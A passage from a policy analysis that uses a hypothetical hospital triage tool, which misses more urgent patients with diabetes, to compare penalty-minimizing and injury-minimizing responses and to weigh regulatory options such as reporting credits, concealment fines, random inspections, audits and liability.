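|---|---|---|---|
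| Without diabetes | 1,800 | 90% | 180 |
| With diabetes | 200 | 70% | 60 |
| All | 2,000 | 88% | 240 |

The tool misses 40 more patients with diabetes each year than it would if it flagged 90% of them. This isn't visible in the overall figure of 88%. One day a patient with diabetes has a heart attack after waiting three hours, and a nurse suspects the tool.

A hospital that wants to minimize penalties first checks its files and finds a recent risk assessment, which gives the 88% figure. No patient information leaked, so OCR has no breach to investigate. The frontier AI laws don't apply to hospitals. If the tool is a medical device and the patient died, the hospital may have to report the death within ten working days. Its staff decide they can't show the tool contributed, because a nurse also saw the patient.

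The hospital's lawyers commission a confidential review and write to the vendor to preserve a claim. The most likely federal penalty is probably under the emergency care law, where most settlements cite a failure to screen a patient. The hospital therefore makes sure its records show that somebody examined every patient, and requires a nurse to confirm each of the tool's rankings. The nurses are busy and usually accept the rankings, so the tool still misses about five urgent patients with diabetes a month.

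A hospital that wants to minimize injuries stops using the tool for patients with diabetes that day and has nurses assess them all instead. If there are 4,000 such visits a year and each assessment takes five minutes, this adds about 333 hours of work, which costs $20,000 at $60 an hour. If the nurses catch 90% of the urgent cases, the hospital prevents 40 misses a year for $500 each. It also checks a year of old records, contacts patients who may have gone home too early, and warns the vendor and other hospitals that use the tool. It starts using the tool for these patients again only after testing a corrected version on past cases.

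The second hospital may well pay more. Its count of missed patients, which the first hospital doesn't have, would be strong evidence for a plaintiff, and the patients it calls learn that they may have a claim. Discrimination laws could add to the risk, depending on which patients the tool misses. A regulator that wanted hospitals to act like the second one would have to make it less expensive to look for injuries or more expensive to ignore them.

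### Rules that would reward preventing injuries

**Credit for prompt reports.** A regulator could reduce or waive a penalty if a company reports a problem before anyone complains. CSIS recommends a federal AI incident database modeled on the US aviation system that lets pilots report mistakes confidentially. Such a database would help the second hospital warn others without risking a fine.

If companies get credit for reporting incidents, a careless company could reduce its penalty just by filing a form, and regulators could receive thousands of trivial reports. The credit may also be too small to matter. The 20% discount OCR gave Providence would save an AI developer $200,000 on a $1 million fine. Confidential reporting also doesn't protect a hospital from lawsuits by its patients unless the law keeps the reports out of court, which would deprive injured people of evidence.

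**Higher penalties for concealment than for the incident.** Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $2 million in lawsuits and lost business, and a hidden incident has a one in five chance of being discovered. If it is discovered, the company pays the same $2 million plus a fine for hiding it. The fine would have to exceed $8 million for reporting to be cheaper on average, which is eight times the maximum fine for a first violation of the state AI laws. The chance of discovery may be low. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find hidden incidents.

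But a company can hide only what it knows about, so a large fine for hiding missed patients gives the first hospital another reason not to count them. Such a fine therefore works only alongside a duty to look, such as a requirement to measure a triage tool's errors for different groups of patients.

**Checking assessments against real systems.** Regulators could pick some companies at random and test whether their AI systems behave as their assessments claim. OCR's audits in 2016 and 2017 looked only at documents, and the first hospital would have passed a similar check. An inspector who examined the records of 50 urgent patients with diabetes would probably find that the tool had missed about 15 of them, instead of the five that a 90% detection rate implies.

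Inspectors need to know where to look, though. They can divide a hospital's patients into hundreds of groups, and a tool will seem to do badly for some of them by chance. Inspections also require medical and technical experts, whom regulators struggle to hire, and a vendor can update its model the week after an inspection. Random checks would probably work best where a bad result is easy to recognize and the system doesn't change often.

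Developers pay for the yearly audits that Illinois requires from 2028, so the audits don't depend on a public budget. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that a developer's framework must describe how the developer makes sure that staff follow it, so the auditor has something to check besides the document.

Gallagher objects that an audit is only as good as the standard behind it. She expects Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance framework, because she thinks the company designed the framework to be easy to meet. She prefers the model of financial accounting, in which an independent board writes the rules that auditors apply. But AI may change too quickly for anyone to write lasting standards, as the policy analyst Dean Ball has argued. And Illinois's audits cover developers, so no auditor would examine the hospital.

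Letting injured people sue would tie what a company pays more closely to the harm it causes. Lawsuits can also cost a company far more than a regulator's fine. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, according to CSIS. That is 1,500 times the maximum fine for a first violation under the state AI laws. Patients can already sue a hospital for malpractice, but New York and Illinois don't let people sue under their frontier AI laws.

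Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that more liability would make many AI systems safer. They expect insurers to respond by bringing in lawyers or requiring symbolic safeguards, as they have in cybersecurity, because insurers have too little data to know which safeguards work. They see more promise in required reporting, which could supply that data. Their argument is weaker for frequent, visible harms such as car crashes, which they accept insurers may price well.

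The companies that get sued also aren't reliably the ones with the worst conduct. Only 4% of BakerHostetler's incidents with fewer than 1,000 people notified led to a lawsuit, and most of those suits were against companies with more than $5 billion in revenue. Before patients could sue over the triage tool, they would have to learn that it had ranked them too low, and nobody at the first hospital has counted those patients.
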